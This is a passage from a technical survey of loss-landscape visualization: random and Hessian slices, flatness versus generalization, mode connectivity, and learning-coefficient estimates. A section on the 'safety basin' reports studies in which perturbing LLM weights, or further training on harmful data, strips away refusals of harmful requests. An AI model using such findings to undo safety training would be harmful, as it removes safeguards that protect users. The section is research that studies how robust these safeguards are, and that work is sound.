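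Gabdullin (2024), in *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes*, reports such "value explosion" in four of six kinds of network. In each of those four, the loss rose so high in at least one setting that the plot was useless, and the usual form of filter normalization did not prevent this in any network prone to it. The other two kinds were MobileNet, a compact image classifier, and a vision transformer. Batch normalization rescales outputs, but it does not prevent the explosions in normal use, because the network then relies on averages stored during training, which are wrong for the altered weights. When Gabdullin had the network recompute the averages for every batch, the explosions stopped in the ResNets, a family of image classifiers, but not in LeNet, AlexNet or SqueezeNet. Recomputing the averages also means that the plot describes a slightly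 different network from the one people use. Gabdullin's plots cover an unusually wide region, with coefficients from −20 to 20 where Li and colleagues often used −1 to 1, so explosions may be rarer in ordinary plots.

### Bowls and rough terrain

The best-known pictures from Li and colleagues compare the 56-layer network ResNet-56 with and without its standard skip connections, which carry the input of each block of layers around the block and add it to the output. The standard network appears at the bottom of a smooth bowl, while the version without skip connections appears among ridges and pits, with large regions where the downhill direction doesn't point toward the trained network.

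The contrast grows with depth. Without skip connections, a 20-layer network had a fairly smooth plot, and a 110-layer network looked even rougher than the 56-layer one. With skip connections, the innermost contours had almost the same size and shape at 20 layers and at 110. Networks with more filters per layer also had smoother plots.

Every slice through a convex surface (one that curves upward or stays straight in every direction, everywhere) is itself convex, so a ridge in the picture proves that the full surface isn't convex, whatever the other dimensions contain. The training results are also consistent with the picture. ResNet-56 without skip connections needed an initial step size 10 times smaller than the standard version, and a 156-layer network without them could not be trained. Some of the steepness in the deeper networks may come from random changes compounding from layer to layer,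 but that compounding is itself a real sensitivity to the weights.

Li and colleagues also use the plots to explain why training usually starts well. A network that assigns equal probability to ten classes has a loss of $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, and typical networks start below 2.5. The smooth bowls in the plots rise to a loss of 4 or more before the terrain gets rough, so they argue that training probably begins inside the bowl. This argument is weaker, because the starting point is almost certainly not on the plotted plane, and two points with the same loss can lie in very different terrain.

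Li and colleagues warn, in a passage headed "Are we really seeing convexity?", that a slice shaped like a smooth bowl proves much less about the loss surface than one with a ridge. A convex-looking slice shows that upward curvature outweighs downward curvature on average, but the surface may still curve downward in some directions.

Li and colleagues therefore computed the largest and the most negative eigenvalue of the Hessian at each point of the plotted plane, which account for curvature in all directions, including those outside the plane. They then mapped the size of the negative eigenvalue as a fraction of the positive one. The fraction was small where the plots looked convex, and for DenseNet, another network with many skip connections, it stayed below 1% over a large part of the plot. Negative curvatures were large where the plots looked rough. This check is better evidence than the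 surface plots, because the random directions affected only where they measured the curvature, not which curvatures they could find.

### Why random slices hide saddles

The warning about averages has a short derivation. Let $\eta$ be a random direction whose coordinates are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. If $H$ is the Hessian at the trained network, the curvature of the plot along $\eta$ is $\eta^T H \eta$. A cloud of such random directions looks the same from every angle, so we can measure its coordinates along the eigenvectors of $H$ instead of along the original parameters. Call the new coordinates $z_1, \dots, z_n$. They too are independent draws from the same bell curve, and

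$$\eta^T H \eta = \lambda_1 z_1^2 + \lambda_2 z_2^2 + \dots + \lambda_n z_n^2$$

where the $\lambda$s are the curvatures of the full surface. Each $z^2$ has mean 1 and variance 2. The curvature on the page therefore has

$$\text{mean } \operatorname{tr}(H) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{variance } 2\operatorname{tr}(H^2)$$

The trace, $\operatorname{tr}(H)$, is the sum of all the curvatures, and $\operatorname{tr}(H^2)$ is the sum of their squares. Negative curvatures lower the trace, but if the positive ones outweigh them by enough, the plot still bends upward along nearly every random line.

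Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing High-Dimensional Loss Landscapes with Hessian Directions*, describe a made-up surface that at one point has 1,000 curvatures of +1, 800 of −1 and one of 0. (One formula in the paper gives 900 negative curvatures, but the traces it reports for a similar example imply 800.) The loss falls along 800 perpendicular directions, so the point is not a minimum. But the curvature plotted along a random direction has a mean of $1000 - 800 = 200$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2 \times 1800} = 60$, so the plot bends downward only if that curvature is more than three standard deviations below the mean.

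A plane gives a little more chance of seeing the saddle, since it contains many lines. When Böttcher and Wheeler drew 10,000 random planes, only about 0.5% showed a saddle, and the rest looked like minima. We can roughly check this. If many curvatures contribute and none dominates, the numbers in the plot's own two-by-two Hessian are close to normally distributed, and the probability that a random plane shows a saddle is about

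$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \exp\left(-\frac{(\operatorname{tr} H)^2}{4 \operatorname{tr}(H^2)}\right)$$

For this example the formula gives 0.3%, a little lower than the simulation. It also covers a surface with equal numbers of +1 and −1 curvatures, where the trace is zero. There it gives 71%, so even a perfectly balanced saddle doesn't look like a saddle in about three planes out of ten. Böttcher and Wheeler's 2022 paper puts this failure rate at 25%, using a formula that wrongly treats the plot's two curvatures as independent. Their 2024 book chapter in *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks* gives 30% and corrects the misprinted count.

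Enough random slices give a good estimate of the trace. Böttcher and Wheeler fit a parabola to the loss along each random line and average the curvatures, which requires no second derivatives. In examples with about 1,000 parameters and true traces of 0 and 600, they needed between 1,000 and 10,000 slices to keep the errors below about 2 to 4, whereas a published contour plot uses two random directions. On their surface where the curvature along random lines has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 60, a single line can easily give a curvature 30% too high or too low, so two networks whose plots differ by that much may not differ at all.

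Böttcher and Wheeler also object to Li and colleagues' claim that a plot's curvatures are weighted averages of the full surface's curvatures. They say the averages are over the entries of the Hessian instead. The equation above shows that, along any line, the two descriptions are the same sum in different coordinates. Li and colleagues are wrong only about the weights. Their chi-square weights (squares of bell-curve draws) are right for a line chosen in advance, but a plot's two principal curvatures lie along the lines in the plane where the surface bends most and least, and those lines depend on the surface.

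### Slices along the Hessian's own directions

A random plane can miss a downward direction, so Böttcher and Wheeler look for one deliberately. They plot the loss along two eigenvectors of the Hessian, those with the greatest upward and greatest downward curvature.

For ResNet-56, which has 855,770 parameters, the Hessian has more than 700 billion entries, so writing it out is impractical. But computing the product of the Hessian with any vector $v$ takes little computation. Software computes the gradient of the loss (its slope with respect to each parameter), takes the dot product of the gradient with $v$, and differentiates the result. The Lanczos algorithm, an iterative method, uses many such products to find the eigenvalue farthest from zero. Subtracting this eigenvalue from all the others and running the method again finds the eigenvalue at the other end of the range.

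They applied the method to two classifiers trained on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Parameters | Most negative curvature | Largest positive curvature | Ratio of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | 855,770 | −16.4 | 5,007.9 | 0.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 6,956,298 | −109.1 | 1,937.5 | 5.6% |

Filter-normalized random plots showed both networks at the bottom of a bowl. Plots along the Hessian directions showed both on saddles.

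For DenseNet-121, a step of about 0.2 along the downward direction reduced the training loss to less than a tenth of both its value at the trained network and the lowest value on the random plot. The training algorithm had not reached this much lower point, but the loss on test images was high at that point, so the network there would have been a less useful classifier.

ResNet-56 had little room to improve its training loss, which Böttcher and Wheeler's 2024 chapter gives as 0.00092, with every training image classified correctly. A curvature of −16.4 lowers the loss by about $8.2t^2$ over a distance $t$. Since this kind of loss can't go below zero, a descent at that rate could last for a distance of only about 0.01. Small networks fitted to a smooth curve did slightly better. In a ten-layer network, the best point on the Hessian plot had 26% lower training loss and 6% lower test loss than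 the best point on the random plot. In a two-layer network, the reductions were 9% and 1%. Böttcher and Wheeler note that further ordinary training might have achieved the same.

The two groups agree that a random plane can hide negative curvature, but they disagree about how much this matters. Li and colleagues found that the negative curvatures were small beside the positive ones and concluded that their plots had missed no major feature. Böttcher and Wheeler think small negative curvatures still matter because the loss can keep falling along them for some distance. The ratio of curvatures can't settle the disagreement because it doesn't measure how far the loss keeps falling. The ratio for Böttcher and Wheeler's DenseNet-121 is well above the 1% that Li and colleagues found over much of their DenseNet plot, but the two groups trained their networks separately.

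Böttcher and Wheeler are right that a random plot gives almost no support to the claim that training ended at a true minimum. Dauphin and colleagues' work on saddles had already made true minima doubtful, and both networks in the table turned out to sit on saddles. The negative curvatures don't undermine the weaker claim that a network with skip connections has smoother surroundings than one without, since Li and colleagues found much larger negative curvatures in the rough plots than in the smooth ones.

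Hessian plots are also biased, because they show the two most extreme directions out of millions. Gabdullin estimated the whole Hessian spectrum and found that most curvatures in trained classifiers are close to zero, so a typical direction is far flatter than a Hessian plot suggests. Rescaling the weights can also change the Hessian, which changes both the plotted directions and their curvatures. Neither Hessian plots nor random-direction plots show the path of training well, and Li and colleagues use principal component analysis for that purpose.

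### Does a flatter picture mean better generalization?

Li and colleagues report that, with filter normalization, flatter-looking minima consistently had lower test error, even across different kinds of network. They judged flatness mostly by looking at a few dozen plots. A reviewer of the paper liked the pictures but complained that the conclusions "stayed on an eyeball based analysis".

Later researchers have measured the same thing on many more networks. A filter-normalized plot is in effect a small sample of one particular average. Over many random directions, its mean curvature at the center is

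$$\sum_f \frac{\lVert \theta_f \rVert^2}{k_f} \operatorname{tr}(H_f)$$

where the sum runs over the filters, $k_f$ is the number of weights in filter $f$, and $H_f$ is the part of the Hessian for those weights. Each filter's curvature counts in proportion to the average square of its weights. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, studied a close relative called adaptive sharpness, which scales the change to each weight by the size of that weight. This makes it immune to the rescaling of single units that can fool filter normalization. One version averages over random changes, as a plot does. Another looks for the worst change of a given size, and the main experiments used this one because earlier work had found it more promising.

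They scored each measure with a rank correlation, which is based on how often the sharper of two networks has the higher test error. The correlation is 1 if this is true of every pair of networks, 0 if it is true of half the pairs, and −1 if it is true of none.

Most of their results went against the conjecture. Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, but either sharpness did not predict the errors or the flattest networks did worst. Among 72 versions of CLIP, a model trained on images with captions and then adapted to ImageNet, the flatter ones did consistently worse on unusual images such as sketches. They also compared 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in the random seed used for further training. The copies' error rates on one difficult test ranged from 45% to 95%, but the correlation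 between error and sharpness did not exceed 0.04 on any test set. Measuring sharpness by averaging over random changes instead of taking the worst one led to similar conclusions.

Li and colleagues' finding might still hold for the smaller networks they studied, so Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained 200 ResNets on CIFAR-10. Among ResNets trained with the same image augmentation (random changes to the training images), flatter ones generalized better. Across all the ResNets, the correlation with generalization was 0.30 for one version of the measure and −0.36 for another. So the flatter plot may well belong to the better network if two ResNets differ only in something like the learning rate, but there is no good reason to expect this of networks with different designs or training recipes.

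Part of the problem is that higher learning rates, meaning larger steps in training, lead to flatter minima. High learning rates often help a network trained from scratch, but they can damage one that already has good features from earlier training, such as CLIP. The conjecture would then appear true in the first setting and false in the second for reasons that have little to do with flatness.

Theoretical results on whether flatness implies generalization are also mixed. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found two-layer ReLU networks in which flatness provably implies generalization and others in which some of the flattest solutions generalize badly. In one of the bad cases, algorithms designed to seek flat minima still found solutions that generalize, so something other than flatness must have helped.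 *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) shows that flat minima can generalize poorly even when the loss is convex. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* finds that flatness does not guarantee generalization for a loss used in classification, where the surface flattens anyway as the training loss approaches zero. In its experiments, however, ordinary training didn't converge to the bad flat solutions.

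Recent papers on grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data and only much later begins to generalize, disagree on whether generalization requires flatness. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) uses a measure called relative flatness and finds that pushing a network away from flat regions delays generalization, although encouraging flatness barely improves it. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) finds that flatness isn't necessary, though seeking it can make generalization begin much sooner. The disagreement may partly come from the different measures, and both papers find that flatness has some influence on when generalization begins.

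*Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* also constructs a two-layer network that can fit its data either by memorizing or by finding the shared pattern. Both solutions have the same Hessian trace, so an average over unnormalized random slices could not distinguish them. The overall size of the weights can distinguish them, because with enough training data the solution that generalizes has smaller weights. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) also uses weight size, combining it with sharpness in its guarantees because a rescaling that lowers one often raises the other. Filter normalization roughly multiplies the two together, which may be why it did better than raw plots for Li and colleagues. But a measure can be unaffected by rescaling and still be a poor predictor of generalization. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025), which proposes its own measure, calls this invariance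 necessary but not sufficient, and adaptive sharpness, which failed on the vision transformers, also has it.

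## Claims about basins, barriers and degenerate minima

Random slices predicted generalization poorly. Researchers also use slices to argue that a model's safety training is stable, that two trained networks lie in separate valleys, and that a minimum is shaped like a bowl. Each argument depends on directions that the slice may not contain, and researchers have since made other measurements that help check all three arguments.

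### The safety basin

Peng and colleagues tested chat versions of four open language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna. They drew a random direction, rescaled it layer by layer to match the size of the weights, and moved each model along it, up to half the size of the weights either way. At each step they gave the model 80 harmful requests and counted the answers that contained no stock refusal phrase. On a set of 520 requests, the unchanged models failed to refuse at most 2.5% of the time. As the weights moved away from their original values, the models kept refusing up to a point, and then refusals dropped abruptly. Peng and colleagues call the region before the drop the "safety basin". They found the same shape with another set of requests and with a language model as the judge, and a wider basin in a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2.

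Outside the basin, models can comply with harmful requests or lose the ability to answer ordinary questions. When a Llama 2 model's weights were moved by a quarter of their size along one random direction, it wrote fluent answers and complied with a harmful request. When they were moved equally far the opposite way, it still refused, but it also called a simple arithmetic question unclear. When they were moved by half their size in either direction, it wrote nonsense. The phrase count classifies nonsense as unsafe because it contains no refusal.

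The basin's flat floor and steep walls also depend on how one scores the answers. Peng and colleagues thought the shape was unique to safety, because scores in three subjects of a knowledge test changed more gradually. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found similar basins for mathematics, coding and general knowledge when they marked each generated answer right or wrong. A score based on probabilities gave a smooth curve. For example, a model that always takes the more probable of two options, refusing or complying, still refuses if its probability of refusing falls from 99% to 60%, but complies at 49%. Chen and colleagues think this threshold is only part of the explanation, because the wording of answers often changes within the basin while the answers stay correct.

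Peng and colleagues turned the plots into a score out of 100, the average margin of safety along three random directions. Llama 2 scored 85 and Vicuna 73, and Llama 2 kept slightly more of its refusals after the same further training. But a random score would also rank two models correctly half the time. The score also depends on more than the weights. For an earlier version of Mistral, it fell from 74 to 21 when they removed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation.

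### Random changes and further training

Further training can remove a model's safety behavior, sometimes unintentionally. This can happen even when the basin is wide, because the basin describes only random directions. *AsFT* (2025), which proposes a way to keep further training inside the basin, formally defines the basin using random directions. A random change to billions of weights can be large and still hardly move the model in any particular direction.

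Suppose we add bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 to each of 7 billion weights. The total change has a length of

$$0.003 \times \sqrt{7{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 251$$

which is the radius that Chen and colleagues give for the basin of the model Qwen2.5-7B. But along any one direction chosen in advance, the same noise typically moves the model by only about 0.003. Now imagine a model that loses its refusals as soon as it moves 0.003 along one dangerous direction. Random slices would typically show a basin with a radius of a few hundred, even though the nearest edge is only 0.003 away.

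Chen and colleagues find that different random directions give nearly identical curves, but this doesn't rule out a much closer edge in other directions. If the model failed after moving a fixed distance within a space of 1,000 dangerous directions, nearly all random slices would show the same width. The width would vary a lot from slice to slice if there were only one dangerous direction.

They looked for that edge by training a direction to do as much damage as possible for its length. Every ability they measured collapsed at the smallest step plotted along it. They also plotted lines from Qwen2.5-7B toward three further-trained versions. The plot toward the developers' own long-context version looked like the plot along a random direction. The basin was narrower along the line toward a version trained on general instructions. Refusals collapsed quickly along the line toward a version trained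 on harmful data, while mathematics, coding and general knowledge remained intact.

Chen and colleagues report that common kinds of further training stay inside the basin. The long-context version's weights are a distance of 152 from the original's, and the runs on general instructions moved the weights by 0.25 or 3.14, depending on the learning rate. Their own table contradicts the claim with one model that is 359 from its starting point. More importantly, being within 251 of the original guarantees very little. The shortest run in the table, on harmful data, moved the weights by only 0.071, yet this is more than 20 times as far as the noise typically moves them along that run's direction.

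They do prove a guarantee that covers every direction, for a model with noise added to its weights. If that model scores $p$ on average before further training, and training moves the weights by a distance $r$, its average score afterwards is at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve draw falls below $x$. With $p = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.003$, the guaranteed score falls to 50% at a distance of 0.004 and to about 2% at 0.01. Every run in their table moved farther than that.

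Chen and colleagues also estimate, with 99% confidence, that more than 90% of random directions keep Qwen2.5-7B's safety score perfect for noise of a given size. Their paper is inconsistent about that size, giving values for the basin from 0.003 to 0.03. Even if 99.9% of random directions kept the score perfect, training could still lower it, because training follows the slope of its own loss rather than a random direction.

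They argue that ordinary further training should do less damage than random noise, since it aims to improve the model. Their measurements on a small language model with 127 million parameters don't support this. Random noise that moved the weights a distance of about 56 raised the model's loss on the original kind of text from 3.05 to 3.07. Further training on web text moved the weights only about 0.56 but raised that loss to 3.51. They also report that models more resistant to noise forget less. This was true of a model they had trained with noise added to its weights. But a model trained with a mild form of dropout, another way of adding randomness, withstood noise better than the standard model and still forgot faster on web text and code.

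*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) makes a similar comparison for unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a model. An unlearning edit moved the weights of a 14-billion-parameter model by a distance of 443. Random noise with a length of 404 left the knowledge almost intact, with accuracy falling from 58.3% to 56.2%.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, treat the random direction explicitly as a null model. If further training moved $n$ weights a short distance $\eta$ in a random direction, the expected damage to a safety skill would be about

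$$\frac{\eta^2}{2n}\operatorname{tr}(F)$$

Here $F$ is the Fisher matrix, which measures how strongly small changes to the weights alter the model's output probabilities on examples of that skill. If only a few directions matter much for safety, dividing by billions of weights makes the expected damage tiny. In practice, further training often does far more damage, so they reject the null model.

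Their explanation is that training may start perpendicular to the sensitive directions, but the curvature of the new task's loss bends its path toward them. The distance moved in those directions then grows with the square of training time. Damage grows with the square of that distance, and therefore with the fourth power of time, so doubling a short run multiplies the damage by 16. The proof assumes that the bending occurs. Its simplest form also assumes that the original model behaves exactly as its developers intended. The proof shows how harmless-looking training could erode safety, but it doesn't show that every observed failure happens this way.

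*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) finds that safety training makes the relevant geometry flatter, and that further training on harmless data makes it sharp again in some late layers. If so, even an accurate measurement of every direction around the original model may not describe the geometry around it after a few more training steps.

The slices therefore support the claim that these models tolerate random noise, but not that safety training is hard to undo. Experiments with further training show that it often isn't hard to undo. Peng and colleagues also plot a plane through a model and two further-trained versions of it, and conclude that safety survives as long as training stays inside the basin. This is true by definition, because the basin on that plane is the region where the model remains safe.

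### Barriers on a straight line

To compare two sets of weights, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, researchers often plot the loss along the straight line between them:

$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_A + t\,\theta_B$$

On a straight line between two sets of weights, the midpoint, $t = 0.5$, is their average. *Model Merging* (2026) recounts that Goodfellow and colleagues used such lines in 2014 to connect networks' initial weights to their trained weights. The loss curves along these lines were roughly convex, with no obvious obstacles.

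Error usually rises sharply along the straight line between two trained networks. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starting points. For the VGG-16 design, the error on test images rose to 90% in the middle of the line, no better than guessing among the ten classes. For two kinds of residual network, it peaked at 80% and 66%. A natural conclusion is that the two networks lie in separate valleys with a ridge between them.

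A ring-shaped valley shows why this doesn't follow. Take a loss with three parameters:

$$L(x, y, z) = (x^2 + y^2 - 1)^2 + z^2$$

The loss is zero on a circle of radius 1 and positive everywhere else. Suppose two training runs end at opposite points of the circle, $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(-1, 0, 0)$. The straight line between them passes through the center, where the loss is 1. A vertical slice with $y = 0$ shows two separate pits, while a horizontal slice with $z = 0$ shows the same two points on one continuous ring. Both slices are exact, but only the horizontal one contains a way around the barrier. The loss also falls all the way along a straight line from the center to any point on the ring, so loss can fall steadily along a straight line from a starting point to a solution even when there is a barrier between solutions.

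Garipov and colleagues found a way around the barrier by bending the line. They kept the two trained networks fixed and joined them by two straight segments meeting at a third point. Then they repeatedly picked a random point on the path, measured the loss there, and moved the bend to reduce it. On the ring, we can do the same calculation by hand. With the bend at $(0, b, 0)$, the average loss along the path is

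$$\frac{(1+b^2)^2}{5} - (1+b^2) + \frac{4}{3}$$

The straight line, with $b = 0$, has an average loss of 0.53 and a maximum of 1. The best bend, at $b \approx 1.22$, lowers the average to 0.083 and the maximum to 0.25. A path with more bends would follow the circle more closely. In the real networks, one bend was enough to keep training loss and test error nearly constant along the path.

Their pictures of a 164-layer network show the same contrast as the two slices of the ring. Three independently trained networks all appear isolated on the plane that passes through them, but a plane through two of them and the bend shows a continuous region of low loss connecting the two. Draxler and colleagues independently found such paths in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (2018), using a method from chemistry for tracing low-energy routes.

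Some low-loss paths are trivial: they only rescale the layers of a ReLU network and leave its outputs unchanged. Garipov and colleagues showed that rescaling wasn't the whole explanation by averaging the predictions of the network at one end of a path with those of another network on it. When the second network was at least 40% of the way along, the pair did as well as the two endpoints combined, so networks on the path must differ in what they predict. Two networks can therefore share a low-loss region and still behave differently on individual inputs.

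Some barriers come from the order in which a network stores its hidden units. Suppose one network detects edges with unit 1 and colors with unit 2, and another does the reverse. Averaging their weights gives two units that each mix edge and color detection. Researchers now usually match up the units before drawing a line between the networks, as *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) explains. The paper also connects the shape of the set of minima to such symmetries. On the ring, for example, rotating the $x$ and $y$ coordinates leaves the loss unchanged and moves one solution continuously into the other.

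Later methods found paths in more kinds of network. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) covers more designs, partly by connecting networks layer by layer. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) extends the search to generative models and to contrastive models, which learn by comparing examples. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) connects two small transformers trained on addition modulo 97, and accuracy stays above 99.85% along the whole path.

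Researchers have found low-loss paths between the pairs of solutions they tried, and there is a proof for networks with one hidden layer as they grow large. This evidence is a little weaker than the conclusion in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that the solutions found in practice "are all connected together". *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* conjectures that all solutions to its addition task form one region. Still, a single low-loss path is enough to disprove the claim that a particular pair lies in separate valleys, while a barrier on one line, or even a failed search for a path, can't prove it.

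### Degenerate minima

If a network can move along a valley floor without raising its loss, its minimum isn't the bottom of a simple bowl. At the point $(1, 0, 0)$ on the ring, the curvatures are 8 along $x$, 2 along $z$ and 0 along $y$, the direction of the valley. A random plane through this point still shows a bowl, because only a plane containing the $y$ direction exactly would show the flat direction. Similarly, at a minimum with 100 equally curved directions and 900 flat ones, nearly every random slice curves upward, and none shows that 90% of the directions are flat.

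A minimum is degenerate if some small changes to the parameters leave the loss the same. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues argue that random slices are biased against showing this. They use a number from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, that doesn't depend on choosing a direction. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of parameter space near a minimum where the loss is within $\varepsilon$ of its lowest value. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks toward zero, this volume follows the law

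$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. A smaller $\lambda$ means the volume shrinks more slowly, so the minimum is more degenerate. The constant $c$ sets the scale, and the multiplicity $m$ is a whole number that makes a smaller correction.

With two parameters, $V$ is an area. For $L = w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the points with loss below $\varepsilon$ form a disk of radius $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss doesn't depend on $w_2$, the disk becomes a strip and $\lambda$ falls to ½. The table gives some other cases, counting only points where both parameters lie between −1 and 1:

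| Loss near the minimum | Area with loss below $\varepsilon$ | $\lambda$ | $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | $\pi\varepsilon$ | 1 | 1 |
| $w_1^2$ | $4\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ | ½ | 1 |
| $w_1^4 + w_2^4$ | about $3.7\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ | ½ | 1 |
| $w_1^2 w_2^2$ | $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,(2 + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon})$ | ½ | 2 |
| $w_1^2 w_2^4$ | about $8\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | ¼ | 1 |

Making $\varepsilon$ 100 times smaller shrinks the disk's area 100-fold, the strip's 10-fold and the last area only about 3-fold. The last three surfaces all have zero curvature in every direction at the origin, so the Hessian there is the same for all three.

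The learning coefficient $\lambda$ doesn't measure curvature. Changing the loss from $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ to $100w_1^2 + w_2^2$ makes it much steeper in one direction but leaves $\lambda$ at 1. The coefficient also doesn't change under the rescaling that makes ordinary measures of flatness unreliable. For the two-weight network with loss $(ab - 1)^2$, $\lambda$ is ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), although the second minimum is much sharper.

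### Estimating degeneracy by sampling

Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly, so Hoogland and colleagues send a random walk out from the network's current weights $w^*$. At every step, the walk moves a little downhill on a small batch of data, a little back toward $w^*$, and a little at random. The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = s\left(\text{average loss during the walk} - \text{loss at } w^*\right)$$

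where $s$ controls how strongly the walk avoids high loss. Leaving out the pull back toward $w^*$, the walk visits each point with a probability proportional to $e^{-sL}$. If the loss along one direction is $aw^2$, its average during the walk is $1/(2s)$, so that direction adds ½ to the estimate, however large $a$ is. A direction with loss $aw^4$ adds ¼ and a flat one adds nothing, which matches the exponents in the volume law.

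They applied this throughout the training of a small language model with about 3 million parameters and two attention layers. At each checkpoint they ran 20 walks of 200 steps. They then smoothed the curve of estimates and marked stage boundaries at its plateaus, where the estimate briefly stopped changing. To find out what happened between the boundaries, they measured the model's predictions and attention patterns separately:

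| Training steps | Change in estimate | What other measurements showed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | +26.4 | Learns which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | +22.5 | Learns common short phrases and starts using position |
| 6,500–8,500 | −1.6 | Forms attention heads that look at the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | +8.6 | Forms induction heads, which continue patterns seen earlier in the text |
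| 17,000–50,000 | +1.8 | No significant change found |

The loss fell in every stage, so the dip in the estimate between steps 6,500 and 8,500 does not simply mirror the loss. Training with other random seeds gave similar stages. But the boundaries between stages aren't sharp, because the heads that later form the induction mechanism had begun to work together before step 6,500. The matching stages also don't show that changes in the estimate cause changes in the model, or the reverse.

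The idea of looking for stages comes from Bayesian statistics. There, with $n$ training examples, a region of parameter space competes with others through a score of approximately

$$n \times \text{loss} + \lambda \log n$$

and the lowest score wins. With little data, a highly degenerate region can win despite a higher loss. As $n$ grows, the loss matters more, and the preference can switch abruptly to a less degenerate region that fits better. Ordinary training isn't Bayesian inference, and researchers have seen the two make similar jumps only in small models, so this theory suggests where to look for stages without proving that they must exist.

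The theory also defines $\lambda$ only at a minimum, and most checkpoints during training aren't at one. Hoogland and colleagues cite earlier work in which the estimator was reliable away from minima, and they got stable estimates once the pull toward $w^*$ was strong enough. If the pull is too weak, the walk can escape to a better solution. The wrong step size can also make the estimate diverge or fail to settle.

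Their settings also take the walk far from the limit of small $\varepsilon$ in which the volume law holds. They set $s$ from the batch size, which gives about 22 for the language model. An estimate of 50 then means the average loss during the walk was about 2.3 above the checkpoint's loss, as much as the model's loss fell in the first 900 training steps. The estimates are therefore safer to treat as a consistent way to compare checkpoints than as exact values of $\lambda$.

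Even so, the method again divided training into stages when applied to a second transformer, which had 50,000 parameters and was trained on simple regression problems. The usual Hessian statistics, which measure curvature, showed no such clear boundaries. During two of those stages the estimate fell by 12 and then by 44, while many weights in the normalization layers shrank to zero. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the shrinking weights explain part of the fall, because they leave the model's output insensitive to many of its other parameters.

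## Training paths drawn with principal component analysis

The learning coefficient gives one number for each moment of training. Other researchers plot the path the parameters take. They save the parameters at regular intervals, write each saved copy (a checkpoint) as one row of a table with a column for every parameter, and run PCA on the table. They then plot each checkpoint as a dot and join the dots in order. For ResNet-50 the table has 25 million columns, but the computer can get the same result from the much smaller table of dot products between checkpoints.

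In $N$ dimensions, a random direction captures on average only $1/N$ of a training path's squared movement, so random directions miss nearly all of the path. Li and colleagues plotted a path using the line from the initial to the trained weights as one axis and a random direction as the other. The path looked straight because the random axis showed almost no movement.

They then ran PCA on the checkpoints of VGG-9 networks. Two components accounted for 40% to 90% of the variation. They concluded that the path is "very low dimensional" and linked this to the wide, nearly convex regions in their loss plots.

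They also drew loss contours on the same plane, which combines a slice with a projection. The contours show the loss of networks that lie exactly on the plane, but most of the networks that training visited lie off it, and the dots show only their projections onto it. A dot on the contour for a loss of 1 may therefore represent a network with a different loss.

### The path of a random walk

To judge whether 40% to 90% is a lot, we need to compare it with what PCA gives for a random walk, in which each step goes in a new random direction. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) worked this out in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*.

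In a random walk of $n$ steps of length 1, in a space with many more dimensions than steps, the steps are almost perpendicular to one another. The positions after $s$ and $t$ steps share only the first $\min(s,t)$ steps, so their dot product is close to $\min(s,t)$. PCA can be computed from these dot products alone.

Let $u_t$ be the walk's position along one component at step $t$, up to a scale factor. If $\lambda$ is that component's eigenvalue, the pattern must satisfy

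$$\lambda u_t = \sum_{s=1}^{n} \min(s,t)\, u_s$$

Moving from step $t-1$ to step $t$ adds one more copy of every $u_s$ from $s = t$ onward, so

$$\lambda (u_t - u_{t-1}) = u_t + u_{t+1} + \dots + u_n$$

Subtracting this equation from the one for the next step gives

$$\lambda (u_{t+1} - 2u_t + u_{t-1}) = -u_t$$

The left side measures how sharply the pattern bends, and the right side makes it bend back toward zero in proportion to its height. Smooth waves are the solutions, and the ends of the walk decide which waves fit. Subtracting the average makes the $u$s add up to zero without changing the last two equations. The second equation then makes the pattern level at both ends, and the waves with level ends are cosines:

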